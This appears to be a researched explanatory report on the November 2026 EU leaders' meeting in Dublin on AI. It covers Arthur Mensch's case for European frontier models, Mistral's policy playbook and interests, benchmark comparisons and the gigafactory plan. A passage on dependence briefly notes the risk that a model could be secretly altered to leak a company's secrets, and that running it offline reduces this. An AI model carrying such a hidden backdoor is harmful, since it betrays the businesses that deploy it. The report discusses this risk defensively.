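# Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton's briefing of EU leaders on AI, Dublin, November 2026

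## What was the Dublin meeting, and who were its two guests?

On Friday 13 November 2026 the leaders of the 27 countries of the European Union (EU) met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, joined them as a guest to discuss Europe's ability to compete, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of today's AI, joined them to discuss safety and society. The leaders met in private, and the EU publishes no transcripts of such meetings. The evidence of what the two men told them therefore comes from official summaries and press reports, and the two men's public statements from the same period are a guide to the rest.

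The Dublin meeting was the first at which AI was the EU leaders' main subject. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) calls it their "first in-depth discussion" of AI. They had dealt with AI before, for example in October 2017, when they asked the European Commission for a common European approach to it.

### What an informal meeting can decide

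An informal meeting of EU leaders has the same members as the European Council, where the heads of state or government of the member countries set the EU's general direction. Most are prime ministers, though a few, such as France's, are presidents. The president of the Commission also attends, and the president of the European Council chairs the meeting. According to *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, from the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, the format exists for "open political discussion and strategic reflection".

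An informal meeting differs from a formal one mainly in that it adopts no written conclusions. A formal European Council normally ends with conclusions that all 27 leaders accept and that the Commission and national ministers then treat more or less as instructions. Neither kind of meeting can pass a law, because the EU's treaty gives the European Council no legislative role, so nothing Mensch or Hinton asked for could have become binding that afternoon.

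Informal meetings can still matter. At one in Budapest in November 2024, the leaders adopted a declaration on competitiveness. They also had a guest, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who presented the findings of a study that served as the basis for the discussion, IEU Monitoring reported. But the status of what leaders agree at an informal meeting can be unclear. The other subject in Dublin was who should speak for Europe in the Ukraine peace talks, which Euronews expected to dominate the meeting in *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026). Costa announced an agreed team, but the European Council's summary described the line-up as a proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026).

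António Costa, a former prime minister of Portugal, has presided over the European Council since December 2024. He draws up the agenda and leads the discussion, but he has no vote. In the second half of 2026, Ireland held the presidency of a separate, similarly named body, the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers negotiate and adopt EU laws together with the European Parliament. Member countries take turns holding this presidency for six months each. The country that holds it chairs most ministers' meetings but not the leaders' meetings. Costa therefore ran the Dublin meeting, while Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (Ireland's prime minister), hosted it and his department organised it.

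The European Commission, led by Ursula von der Leyen, is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and runs programmes, and two pieces of its work formed the background to the discussion. One is the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and Parliament and ministers adopted in 2024. Its duties take effect in stages. Bans on a few practices came first, in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The other is InvestAI, a programme to mobilise €200 billion of public and private money for AI. This includes €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI.

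The leaders did have power over spending, as the gigafactories show. The Commission planned seven of them, but on the morning of the meeting Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the plan had yet to take off, because member states were fighting over competitiveness spending in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Every government must agree to that budget, and in practice the leaders settle it among themselves. They were therefore the right audience for a guest hoping to change what Europe spends its money on, though a guest hoping to change EU law would have done better to talk to the Commission or the Parliament.

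### The invitation and the programme

Costa sent his invitation letter on 3 November, under the title *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*. Stanciuc quotes its central sentence as saying that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed". The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) quotes a longer version with "necessary" instead of "needed", possibly because the text was translated on its way from the Belgian news agency Belga. The meaning is the same, but the longer version adds that Costa wanted the discussion because AI was developing so quickly, and that he wanted the leaders to consider both the opportunities and AI's "transformative impact on our economies and societies".

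Costa described the meeting slightly differently to different audiences. The summary of the letter in *Lídri EÚ budú v Dubline rokovať o umelej inteligencii a jej vplyve* (2026), a report from the Slovak news agency TASR on Teraz.sk, lists competitiveness, technological sovereignty, *bezpečnosť* (Slovak for both safety and security) and the consequences of AI's rapid development. In his post on X that evening, Costa put competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" first, followed by the EU's contribution to "international cooperation on AI governance" (common rules and institutions for the technology). He did not mention safety by name.

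AI sovereignty means a country's or bloc's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. In June 2026, the US government cut off all foreign countries from the most powerful models of the American company Anthropic for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). On safety, The Brussels Times pointed to a run of AI-related incidents and to the voluntary code that large American technology companies had signed in September. Costa's quoted words mention none of these events, so their connection to the invitation is an inference, though a plausible one.

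The leaders also received a steering note, a short paper meant to shape the discussion. EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026) reported that, according to the note, providers based outside Europe supply key ingredients of AI: computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. Europe's dependence on them was thus a premise of the meeting before Mensch spoke. The note tied greater European capacity to public and private investment, new infrastructure and affordable clean energy.

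Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, outlined the programme. The leaders were to discuss with Mensch Europe's position in the global AI landscape, and with Hinton AI safety, cybersecurity, employment and the technology's wider effects on society.

The meeting probably followed that plan, though the accounts do not quite match. The first EconoTimes report places Mensch in the competitiveness discussion and Hinton in the session on AI's social effects. The second, published a few hours later, places both men in the room while the leaders examined fundamental rights, children's rights, democracy, labour markets, market concentration and cybersecurity. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) describes the leaders discussing everything "together with" the two guests, and its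 summary does not separate the sessions. The first report deserves more trust because it matches the programme and draws on the European Council's summary, while the others may have compressed two sessions into one sentence. The accounts do not show whether either man stayed to hear the other, and none describes an exchange between them.

### Three other gatherings

Much of the press called the meeting an "AI summit", which makes it easy to confuse with other events that autumn, two of them also in Dublin.

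Ireland held a separate event named the International AI Summit on 14 October at the RDS, a Dublin exhibition venue. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit* describes a conference of officials, regulators, companies and researchers under the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", with a public live stream. Ireland's enterprise ministry organised the summit, which showcased uses of AI in fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and food production. It opened a "European AI Innovation Month" that ended in Brussels on 17 November.

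On 12 November, the day before the EU leaders discussed AI, the European Political Community, a looser group that extends well beyond the EU, met in the same building, the Convention Centre Dublin. *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026) reports that around 50 leaders attended, including the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Most of the 27 EU leaders only had to stay another day. The larger meeting dealt mainly with Ukraine and regional security, but some reports about AI used photographs of its crowded stage.

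The Commission's Apply AI Summit followed in Brussels on 17 November. It was named after the Commission's strategy for getting European businesses and public bodies to use AI more. Mensch and Hinton's briefing was not part of any of these three events.

### Arthur Mensch

Mensch is a French machine-learning researcher turned entrepreneur. He studied at the École polytechnique, wrote a doctoral thesis on methods for analysing brain scans, and in 2020 joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in Paris. There he was a lead contributor to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. The paper found that, for a fixed budget of computation, the size of a language model and the amount of training text should grow in proportion. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used, and a smaller model trained on more text could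 do better. In April 2023 Mensch founded Mistral in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta, and the company released its first model that September. By the time of the Dublin meeting Mistral was considered Europe's leading developer of AI models, though Hürriyet Daily News said its technology trailed that of American and Chinese competitors.

Mistral became known for its open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, and the developer or its government can cut off their access, as the Europeans had discovered in June. Published weights cannot be withdrawn in the same way, which protects users from being cut off but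 is a problem if the model is later found to be dangerous. A frontier model, which may be open or closed, is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Mistral is often called a "European champion", meaning a European company that governments favour as a rival to the foreign leaders of its industry.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and took a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1978, when few researchers believed in neural networks, the approach he had chosen. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples as a procedure changes the strengths of the connections. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that a procedure called backpropagation could teach a network useful internal features. It works backwards from an error in the output, calculates how much each connection contributed,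 and adjusts each one a little to shrink the error. Developers still use it to train today's large models. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an image recognition contest. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and much of the field turned to neural networks. Google bought their small company the next year, and Hinton worked there part-time until May 2023, when he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. His work used tools from physics, above all in the Boltzmann machine, an early network that he and others built on ideas from statistical mechanics. He is not a physicist, though the prize has led some reports, including one in The Brussels Times, to call him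 one.

Hinton warns of ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and cyberattacks, and of two more speculative ones, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that happens when AI does the research that improves AI, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described that loop in 1965.

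## What did Arthur Mensch tell the leaders?

Very little of what Mensch told the leaders has been made public. Xinhua's *Les dirigeants de l'UE réunis à Dublin pour discuter d'IA* (2026) sets out the programme and Euronews names the subjects discussed, but neither quotes anything he said in the room. The best guide is the case he was making in public that autumn, though he may well have trimmed it for this audience.

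EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026) reported the next day that the leaders gave priority to investment, infrastructure and access to energy, and weighed Europe's reliance on outside suppliers. Mensch had campaigned on all of these issues for months, but the steering note had also raised them before he spoke, so the leaders' attention to them is not evidence that he persuaded anyone.

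### Why he thinks dependence is dangerous

Mensch published his main statement of the autumn, an essay titled "Build or surrender", on LinkedIn on 15 October, four weeks before Dublin. In it he disputed a view then popular in Brussels, that Europe should leave frontier models to the United States and China and concentrate on using AI well. Von der Leyen had taken roughly that line in her State of the Union address in September, so Mensch was probably briefing one of his opponents in Dublin. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling the idea "a fundamental mistake" that would bring "economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations".

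His argument starts with the internet, where Europeans built applications and left the platforms to American companies. European businesses now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, points out that this is more than the EU's annual budget. Mensch uses the sum as a precedent for AI, but it covers cloud and software of every kind, so it is little help in estimating what AI itself will cost.

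Mensch expects worse with AI because closed models have owners, whereas the internet runs on open protocols, shared technical rules that belong to nobody. The owner of a closed model can raise the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw a version, and everyone who has built on it bears the consequences. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mensch pointed to the June cut-off of Anthropic's models and stressed that the decision was made outside Europe and for non-European reasons. Huxiu says the cut-off lasted 18 days, while other reports say two weeks.

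Mensch, the head of Mistral, called open-weight models only part of the answer, writing that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence". He argued that Europeans who build none of their own have no say in which models are released next, when, or under which licence.

Mensch also argues in the essay that, for its security, a state must be able to inspect and alter the systems it uses and count on keeping them. He holds that a model under someone else's control cannot guarantee this for long. This matters more as models are used in cyber defence and critical infrastructure. In May, he made a similar argument about weapons when he rejected Pope Leo's criticism of military AI, saying that Europe needed its own tools to deter rivals who use the technology, according to RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* (2026).

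On 20 October, on a talk show of the European Technology Network, he put the economic point more bluntly. He said that if Europe stopped building frontier models it would get "leftovers", and that applications built on American or Chinese models would give it a "big trade balance problem". Suppose, for illustration, that a European company charges €100 for a service and pays €40 of that to an American lab for the underlying model. Every sale then includes an import, so the better European applications sell, the more money leaves Europe. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, said in a Politico interview cited by Constantin that software companies now spend on AI models part of what they used to spend on engineers' salaries. Most of that money used to stay in Europe and now leaves.

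### What Europe lacks

Mensch had described the gaps in more detail on 12 May, when he spoke for about 90 minutes to an inquiry of the French National Assembly. He warned that Europe had two years to act or it would remain a customer of American and Chinese suppliers, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. On that timeline, the leaders in Dublin had about 18 months left. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, lists the weaknesses Mensch named at the hearing: too little investment, slow administration, a lag in energy, and a failure to use public procurement (what governments and other public bodies buy) as an industrial weapon.

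The supporting figures are in *European AI: a playbook to own it*, a policy paper from Mistral AI. Mensch presented it in Brussels on 7 April (Praas, Balland and Ríos, *Can Europe have its AI moment?*, 8 April 2026).

The playbook says Europe relies on non-EU providers for over 80% of its digital infrastructure. It also says ordinary data centres are inadequate for frontier models, which need at least 100 kilowatts of power per server rack and liquid cooling.

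Europe has 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States and around 40% for China. European insurers and pension funds invest less than 1% of their assets in AI and similar technology, while their American counterparts invest 5 to 10%.

Customers are also scarce, with only 20% of EU enterprises using AI. For small and medium-sized firms, Mistral's playbook gives 11% in one place and 12% in another. Huxiu reports about 19%, based on 2025 data from the EU statistics office, so Mistral's figures may be out of date.

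Mistral counts Europe's nuclear, wind, hydro and solar power as an advantage. It says the wait for permits and grid connections holds data centres back.

### What he wants governments to do

The playbook contains 22 measures. There is no evidence that Mensch presented them to the leaders in Dublin, and press accounts of his October essay describe his argument more than any specific proposals. But the playbook is the fullest statement of what his company wants, and it includes a funding source for many of the measures.

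Mistral wants public bodies in the EU, which spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, to prefer European companies in strategic sectors, including AI. To qualify, a company would need its seat and substantial operations in the EU, and no person or company from outside the EU could hold decisive control over it. A public body could still buy elsewhere if no suitable European product existed, if the need was urgent, or if its systems would not otherwise work together. The EU's own institutions would use European AI by default, justify each exception, and spend at least €20 million a year developing and deploying such AI.

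This preference is appealing partly because it needs almost no new budget. But whenever a foreign product would have been cheaper or better, the public body spends more or gets a worse product, at the taxpayer's expense. Mensch made the same case to the French deputies in May. Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports that he cited 50% of Europe's GDP as the reason procurement should serve European businesses. That is roughly the share of all public spending, including pensions and salaries, whereas purchases of €2 trillion are not much more than a tenth of GDP.

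**Data centres.** The main instrument is an offtake agreement, in which a government commits to buying a certain amount of computing from a European provider for years ahead. The provider can use this guaranteed income to raise money from investors and banks and build the capacity. Governments pay as the capacity comes into service, but they carry much of the risk because they may owe the money even if they need less computing than they ordered. The EU's planned gigafactories would be part of this effort. Mistral also wants dense AI data centres to get priority in energy planning and faster permits, which would disadvantage others waiting for the same grid connection.

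Public contracts for computing would also require data to be stored and processed in the EU, majority voting rights in European hands, high energy efficiency, and models that are open-source or available under a dual licence. Above a certain size, developers training a model in the EU would have to use certified European infrastructure, particularly for the public sector and other critical uses. Mistral would attach these rules to the Cloud and AI Development Act, a planned EU law. The Commission was moving in a similar direction. *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session* (Bracy, 2026) describes officials at an earlier conference in Dublin turning from regulation to sovereignty, hours before the Commission unveiled a package on chips, cloud and AI infrastructure.

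**Tax credits and vouchers.** Businesses that adopt certified European AI infrastructure would get a tax credit worth 20% of the cost, or 30% for small firms and businesses in strategic sectors. National treasuries would fund the credits, since they collect company taxes. Small firms could also get computing vouchers from national development banks such as Bpifrance in France and KfW in Germany.

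**Private capital.** Insurers in the EU must hold capital against risky investments. Mistral puts the effective requirement for funds that invest in AI at 30 to 50%, so an insurer that invests €100 million must set aside another €30 million to €50 million. Mistral wants supervisors to treat AI more like infrastructure or green projects, which have a much lower requirement. It also proposes an official label for AI venture funds that would allow public co-investment. Lowering the capital requirement would cost governments little, but insurers and ultimately their policyholders would take on the risk.

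**Simpler rules.** Companies would report incidents once, on a single EU platform, instead of separately under several laws. A company that met one requirement would be exempt from equivalent ones elsewhere, and no new rule would apply until its standards and guidelines existed. The proposal covers the AI Act and the laws on data protection and cybersecurity. Mistral says it wants to keep the aims of these laws and cut the duplication. The public cost would be modest, mainly for building the platforms.

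Under a **copyright levy**, every company that sells AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, would pay a share of its revenue into a European fund for culture and new content. In return, none of them would be liable for having trained on material that anyone can read on the web. The companies might pass the cost on to their customers through higher prices, and authors and publishers would give up a legal claim in exchange for money that may not reach them.

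A smaller proposal would give AI specialists from abroad a four-year visa within 15 working days, for a €1,000 fee paid by their employers. Another would create a fund for doctoral students who split their time between a university and an AI company. EU programmes would provide €100 million a year, and the companies would match it with the help of tax breaks.

### What Mistral sells, and what it would gain

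Mistral sells AI models and products built on them, and increasingly also the computing they run on, through Mistral Compute. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the software vendor Kilo, reports that Mistral's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its continuing contracts) passed $400 million in early 2026. It also lists a data centre in Paris and a €1.2 billion site in Sweden due in 2027. Mistral is also a partner, with Bpifrance, the Emirati state fund MGX and the American chipmaker Nvidia, in a far larger campus near Paris. *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, a post on the personal blog Letters from Prometheus, puts the investment in that campus at about €8.5 billion.

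In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more capital. It needs customers for that capacity, and long-term government purchase commitments would provide them. These commitments and the procurement preference would bring Mistral revenue more directly than anything else in the playbook. The preference would favour its models as well as its data centres.

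The playbook's tax credits would benefit Mistral less consistently, because they reward the use of European infrastructure, whatever model runs on it. Huxiu reports that a German search engine, apparently Ecosia, replaced Mistral's models with Chinese open-weight ones on European servers and halved its costs. A customer like that might collect the credit and pay Mistral nothing, unless it rented the servers from Mistral Compute.

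Some of the lesser provisions would also benefit Mistral. AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million would have to submit environmental assessments before they could win public contracts. Mistral's revenue was below that threshold at the start of the year, while its largest American competitors were far above it. The assessments would use the electricity mix of the place where the computing happens, which favors companies that use France's mostly nuclear grid. Whether a company counts as European would also depend on who controls it, not on who owns shares. That matters for Mistral because, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence, the EU risks being colonized*, Samsung led its September funding round, and Nvidia and the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz are shareholders.

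Mistral would have to pay the copyright levy, but larger rivals would pay more because it is a share of revenue. The legal protection would also be very valuable to any company that trains models.

Some of the governments Mensch addressed already had an interest in Mistral's success. France's public bank is a partner in the campus near Paris. Luxembourg has a partnership with Mistral, which its prime minister announced in person, and O'Sullivan lists Luxembourg among the new investors in September. If that means the state, Luxembourg's government already owned part of Mistral when Mensch spoke in Dublin.

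When Politico asked about the dispute in October, a Mistral spokesperson repeated that walking away from frontier models would be a "strategic mistake", but did not address the company's own interest in the matter. Cornelißen finds it unsurprising that the head of Europe's best-known frontier lab wants European frontier models, but thinks this does not make Mensch wrong, and adds that the other side has interests too. Legora, a Swedish legal software company whose chief executive argues for applications over models, runs its whole business on models it buys. Mistral comes closest to addressing its own interest in the playbook, where it describes the proposals as "not just for us, but for the entire ecosystem". That is formally true, since any company under European control could qualify. But few of them sell both advanced models and the data centres to run them on, so a good part of the money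 would probably go to Mistral for some years.

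## How strong is the case for building European AI?

Mensch stands to profit from much of what he recommends, so his case needs evidence from other sources. By late 2026 there was good evidence that a European company could build a capable model, but less evidence that such a model would make Europe independent, because Europe imports most of what a model runs on.

### How Mistral compares with its rivals

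In early September 2026 Mistral was some way behind the leading AI labs. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, ranked the top seven labs on its Intelligence Index on 4 September, and Mistral was not among them. Anthropic and OpenAI came first, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and Google.

Mistral's position improved a month later with Mistral Large 4, which it previewed on 6 October and released with open weights on 29 October. Mistral says the model has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. On 2 December Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page of test results, listed Large 4 with a score of 26. Mistral's best earlier model on the page, Medium 3.5, had a score of 5.

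It is harder to measure how far Large 4 is behind the leading models. The index averages nine tests of office work, coding, science and general ability, and Artificial Analysis changes the tests as models improve. In September, using version 4.3 of the index, it gave 53 points each to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 42 to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-best open-weight model. Large 4's score comes from version 5, so the scores don't show that Large 4 is half as good as Fable.

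Scores from the same weeks are a safer guide. Artificial Analysis rated the October preview of Large 4 about level with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). The full release scored only one point higher. In November, Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI and Google released new models that scored near the top. Large 4 is a good open-weight model but well short of the frontier.

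Large 4 does better in coding, where Mistral concentrated its training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on tasks at a computer's command line, Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 and 40% for GLM-5.3, the strongest Chinese model in the comparison. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. In blind comparisons of answers, human graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases, but preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%.

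Mistral chose which of these results to publish, so they probably make the company look better than it is. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but a chart in Mistral's own announcement shows it scoring 51% on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, behind two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%).

Price is a weakness too. Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. The final version costs $2.06 per task, about half the preview's price, so the gap has narrowed but probably not closed.

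Mistral also has far less money than the American labs. Its €3 billion round in September was the largest ever for a European technology company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*), but OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round in March 2025. When Mistral's annual recurring revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had just put her company's at more than $20 billion, about 50 times as much. The comparison with China is less discouraging. Z.ai raised only about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its models are as good as Mistral's.

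The gap in computing power is wider still. Stock said Mistral trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France. Data centre capacity is usually given in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, had 946 megawatts in September 2026, nearly 95 times as much as Mistral's cluster.

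These figures both support and weaken Mensch's case. If 10 megawatts was enough to match the best Chinese open-weight models at coding, it is hard to argue that Europe cannot build useful models. But that also weakens the argument that a European lab needs enormous public data centres to stay in business. Such centres matter mainly for catching up with the closed American models, which is much more expensive.

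### What Europe would still depend on

AI needs electricity, chips, data centres to house the chips and models to run on them. A European model company changes Europe's position on some of these much more than on others.

Building European AI changes least for chips. Mistral does not make any, and its data centres run on processors that Nvidia designs in the United States and has manufactured in Taiwan. The EU also plans to use American chips. The European Commission says in *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* that it has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the companies building the gigafactories can get the hardware.

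The US government has already considered limiting that supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before it took effect. A chip ban would hurt more slowly than a ban on models, since the chips already in European data centres would keep working for years. Europe also has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

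Mistral's cloud services can help its own customers but not yet Europe as a whole. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a June Commission report that lists the five largest cloud providers in the EU, all American. According to the report, relying on them exposes European data to access by foreign authorities and puts the continuity of services at risk. A bank that moves its AI work to Mistral's servers avoids most of these risks. But Mistral, which runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, is still tiny next to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and most European companies also keep their ordinary software and data with those three.

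Mistral makes the most difference in models. A hospital that downloads Large 4 can keep using it whatever the US government does or whatever happens to Mistral. But the same is true of Chinese open-weight models, so a European company that only wants a model nobody can take away already has several to choose from.

Stock gave Nolan two reasons to avoid Chinese models. Beijing might restrict exports of later models, and someone could have altered a model to leak a company's secrets. The first is a good reason to want a European developer, because a company can keep using a model it has downloaded, but that model will go out of date. The second risk is hard to rule out, because nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it would leak secrets, but a company can reduce the risk by running the model on servers with no outside connection.

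No model company can do much about energy. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to the same Commission report. Mistral's French sites have access to a mostly nuclear grid, which reduces emissions and dependence on imported gas, but every new data centre adds to demand.

### The gigafactory plan

The EU's main attempt to supply more computing is the gigafactory plan. Von der Leyen announced it in Paris in February 2025 as the €20 billion part of InvestAI. By the time the call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, the total had grown to about €30 billion for up to seven sites. About €10 billion of that is to come from the EU and its member countries, and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The private €20 billion is a different figure from the €20 billion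 in InvestAI.

The public money pays for computing time once a site is running, the same kind of purchase commitment that Mistral asks for in its playbook. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU promises to buy time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match what the EU pays. The private consortium finances everything up front and has to find customers for the remaining computing time.

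For a site with €3 billion of computing equipment, the EU could commit up to €510 million, and the countries behind the site would have to commit at least as much. Together that is a little over €1 billion, or 34% of the equipment's cost. The consortium would have to raise the full €3 billion, plus the cost of the buildings and power supply, and earn back about two thirds of the equipment's cost from other customers.

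*EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) puts the maximum public contribution at €1 billion for each of the four smaller sites and €2 billion for each of the three larger ones, which adds up to the €10 billion in the plan. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing bids for the larger type. Portugal offered up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines, and the EU side would match that amount, according to *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (The Portugal Brief, 2026).

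Most of the public money depends on an EU budget that the member countries have not yet agreed on. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which ends in 2027, and another €4 billion is supposed to come from the budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission proposed almost €2 trillion for those seven years, including about €400 billion for a competitiveness fund. Countries that pay in more than they get back want a smaller total, while countries with many farmers or poor regions do not want the new fund to grow at their expense.

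This is a serious problem for bidders. If the countries match the EU's first €1 billion, firm public demand will total €2 billion for seven sites, or less than €290 million each. The Commission estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4 billion to €5 billion. A consortium that bids now would therefore have firm public orders for about 6 or 7% of its costs, and would have to guess whether the rest will come.

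The call for AI gigafactory bids was due to close on 12 November, the day before the leaders met in Dublin. In October the Commission extended it to 3 December because it had received no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so this does not prove a lack of interest. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies were still forming a consortium for a Nordic-Baltic site on 16 November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

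The budget may not be the only cause of the delay. Markus Kemper, head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce, said German investors' worry about the Portuguese bid was bureaucracy. Open Future doubts whether European customers will need this much computing, or this kind. The tender rules seem to reflect the same doubt, since they allow large foreign cloud companies to become anchor customers, meaning big early buyers whose contracts make a site viable. The services those companies sell from the site may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. A gigafactory could therefore open with Microsoft or Amazon as its largest tenant, which would help its finances but do little for Europe's independence.

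### How the seven sites compare with Colossus 2

Sources differ on the number of chips per site. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives at least 75,000 for each of the four medium sites and at least 100,000 for each of the three large ones. Haeck gives ranges of 25,000 to 75,000 for the smaller sites and 40,000 to 100,000 for the larger. McNeil gives at least 100,000 for every site. The low end of each of Haeck's ranges probably describes the first phase of construction and the high end the finished site, since the tender has an initial phase and a later expansion.

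The other number needed is the power per chip, which is about 2 kilowatts. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and storage and the network between racks add a little more. This figure excludes cooling because the 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 also cover only the computing equipment.

| Assumption about the sites | Chips in total | Power at 2 kW per chip | Share of Colossus 2 (946 MW) |
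|---|---|---|---|
| First phase: 4 × 25,000 and 3 × 40,000 | 220,000 | 440 MW | 47% |
| Finished: 4 × 75,000 and 3 × 100,000 | 600,000 | 1,200 MW | 127% |
| All large: 7 × 100,000 | 700,000 | 1,400 MW | 148% |

On the middle assumption, the seven gigafactories, once finished, would together be about a quarter larger than one American data centre was in September 2026. A single large site, at 200 megawatts, would be about a fifth the size of that data centre.

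The result depends heavily on how much power each chip draws. At 1.4 kilowatts, closer to the previous generation of chips, the seven sites would draw 840 megawatts, less than Colossus 2. At 3 kilowatts, which is plausible for the chips on sale when the sites are built, they would draw 1,800 megawatts. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so comparing sites in megawatts understates what a later site can do.

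Colossus 2 has two other advantages. It was already running in September 2026, while the Commission plans to choose the winning bids in early 2027 and give the winners up to 18 months from signature to start operating. If that timetable holds, the gigafactories would open by about the second half of 2028, and the largest American sites will probably have grown by then. Training a frontier model also works best with all the chips close together, because they constantly exchange results. Seven sites spread over at least seven countries can serve many users, but one lab could not easily use them all for a single training run.

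The plan looks better when compared with what Europe has now. Stan reports that the seven sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power. A medium site would have 15 times the power of the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4, so even a modest share of one would be a large increase for a European lab.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much expensive electricity matters. A medium site that draws 150 megawatts for computing might need 180 with cooling, or about 1.6 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of €100 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about €160 million. If American electricity cost half as much, a site there would save €80 million a year. But a site that costs €4 billion to €5 billion, written off over five years, loses €800 million to €1 billion in value annually. Higher power prices therefore add perhaps a tenth to a cost that consists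 mostly of imported chips. Waiting several years for a grid connection could easily do more damage.

### Should Europe build AI or adopt it?

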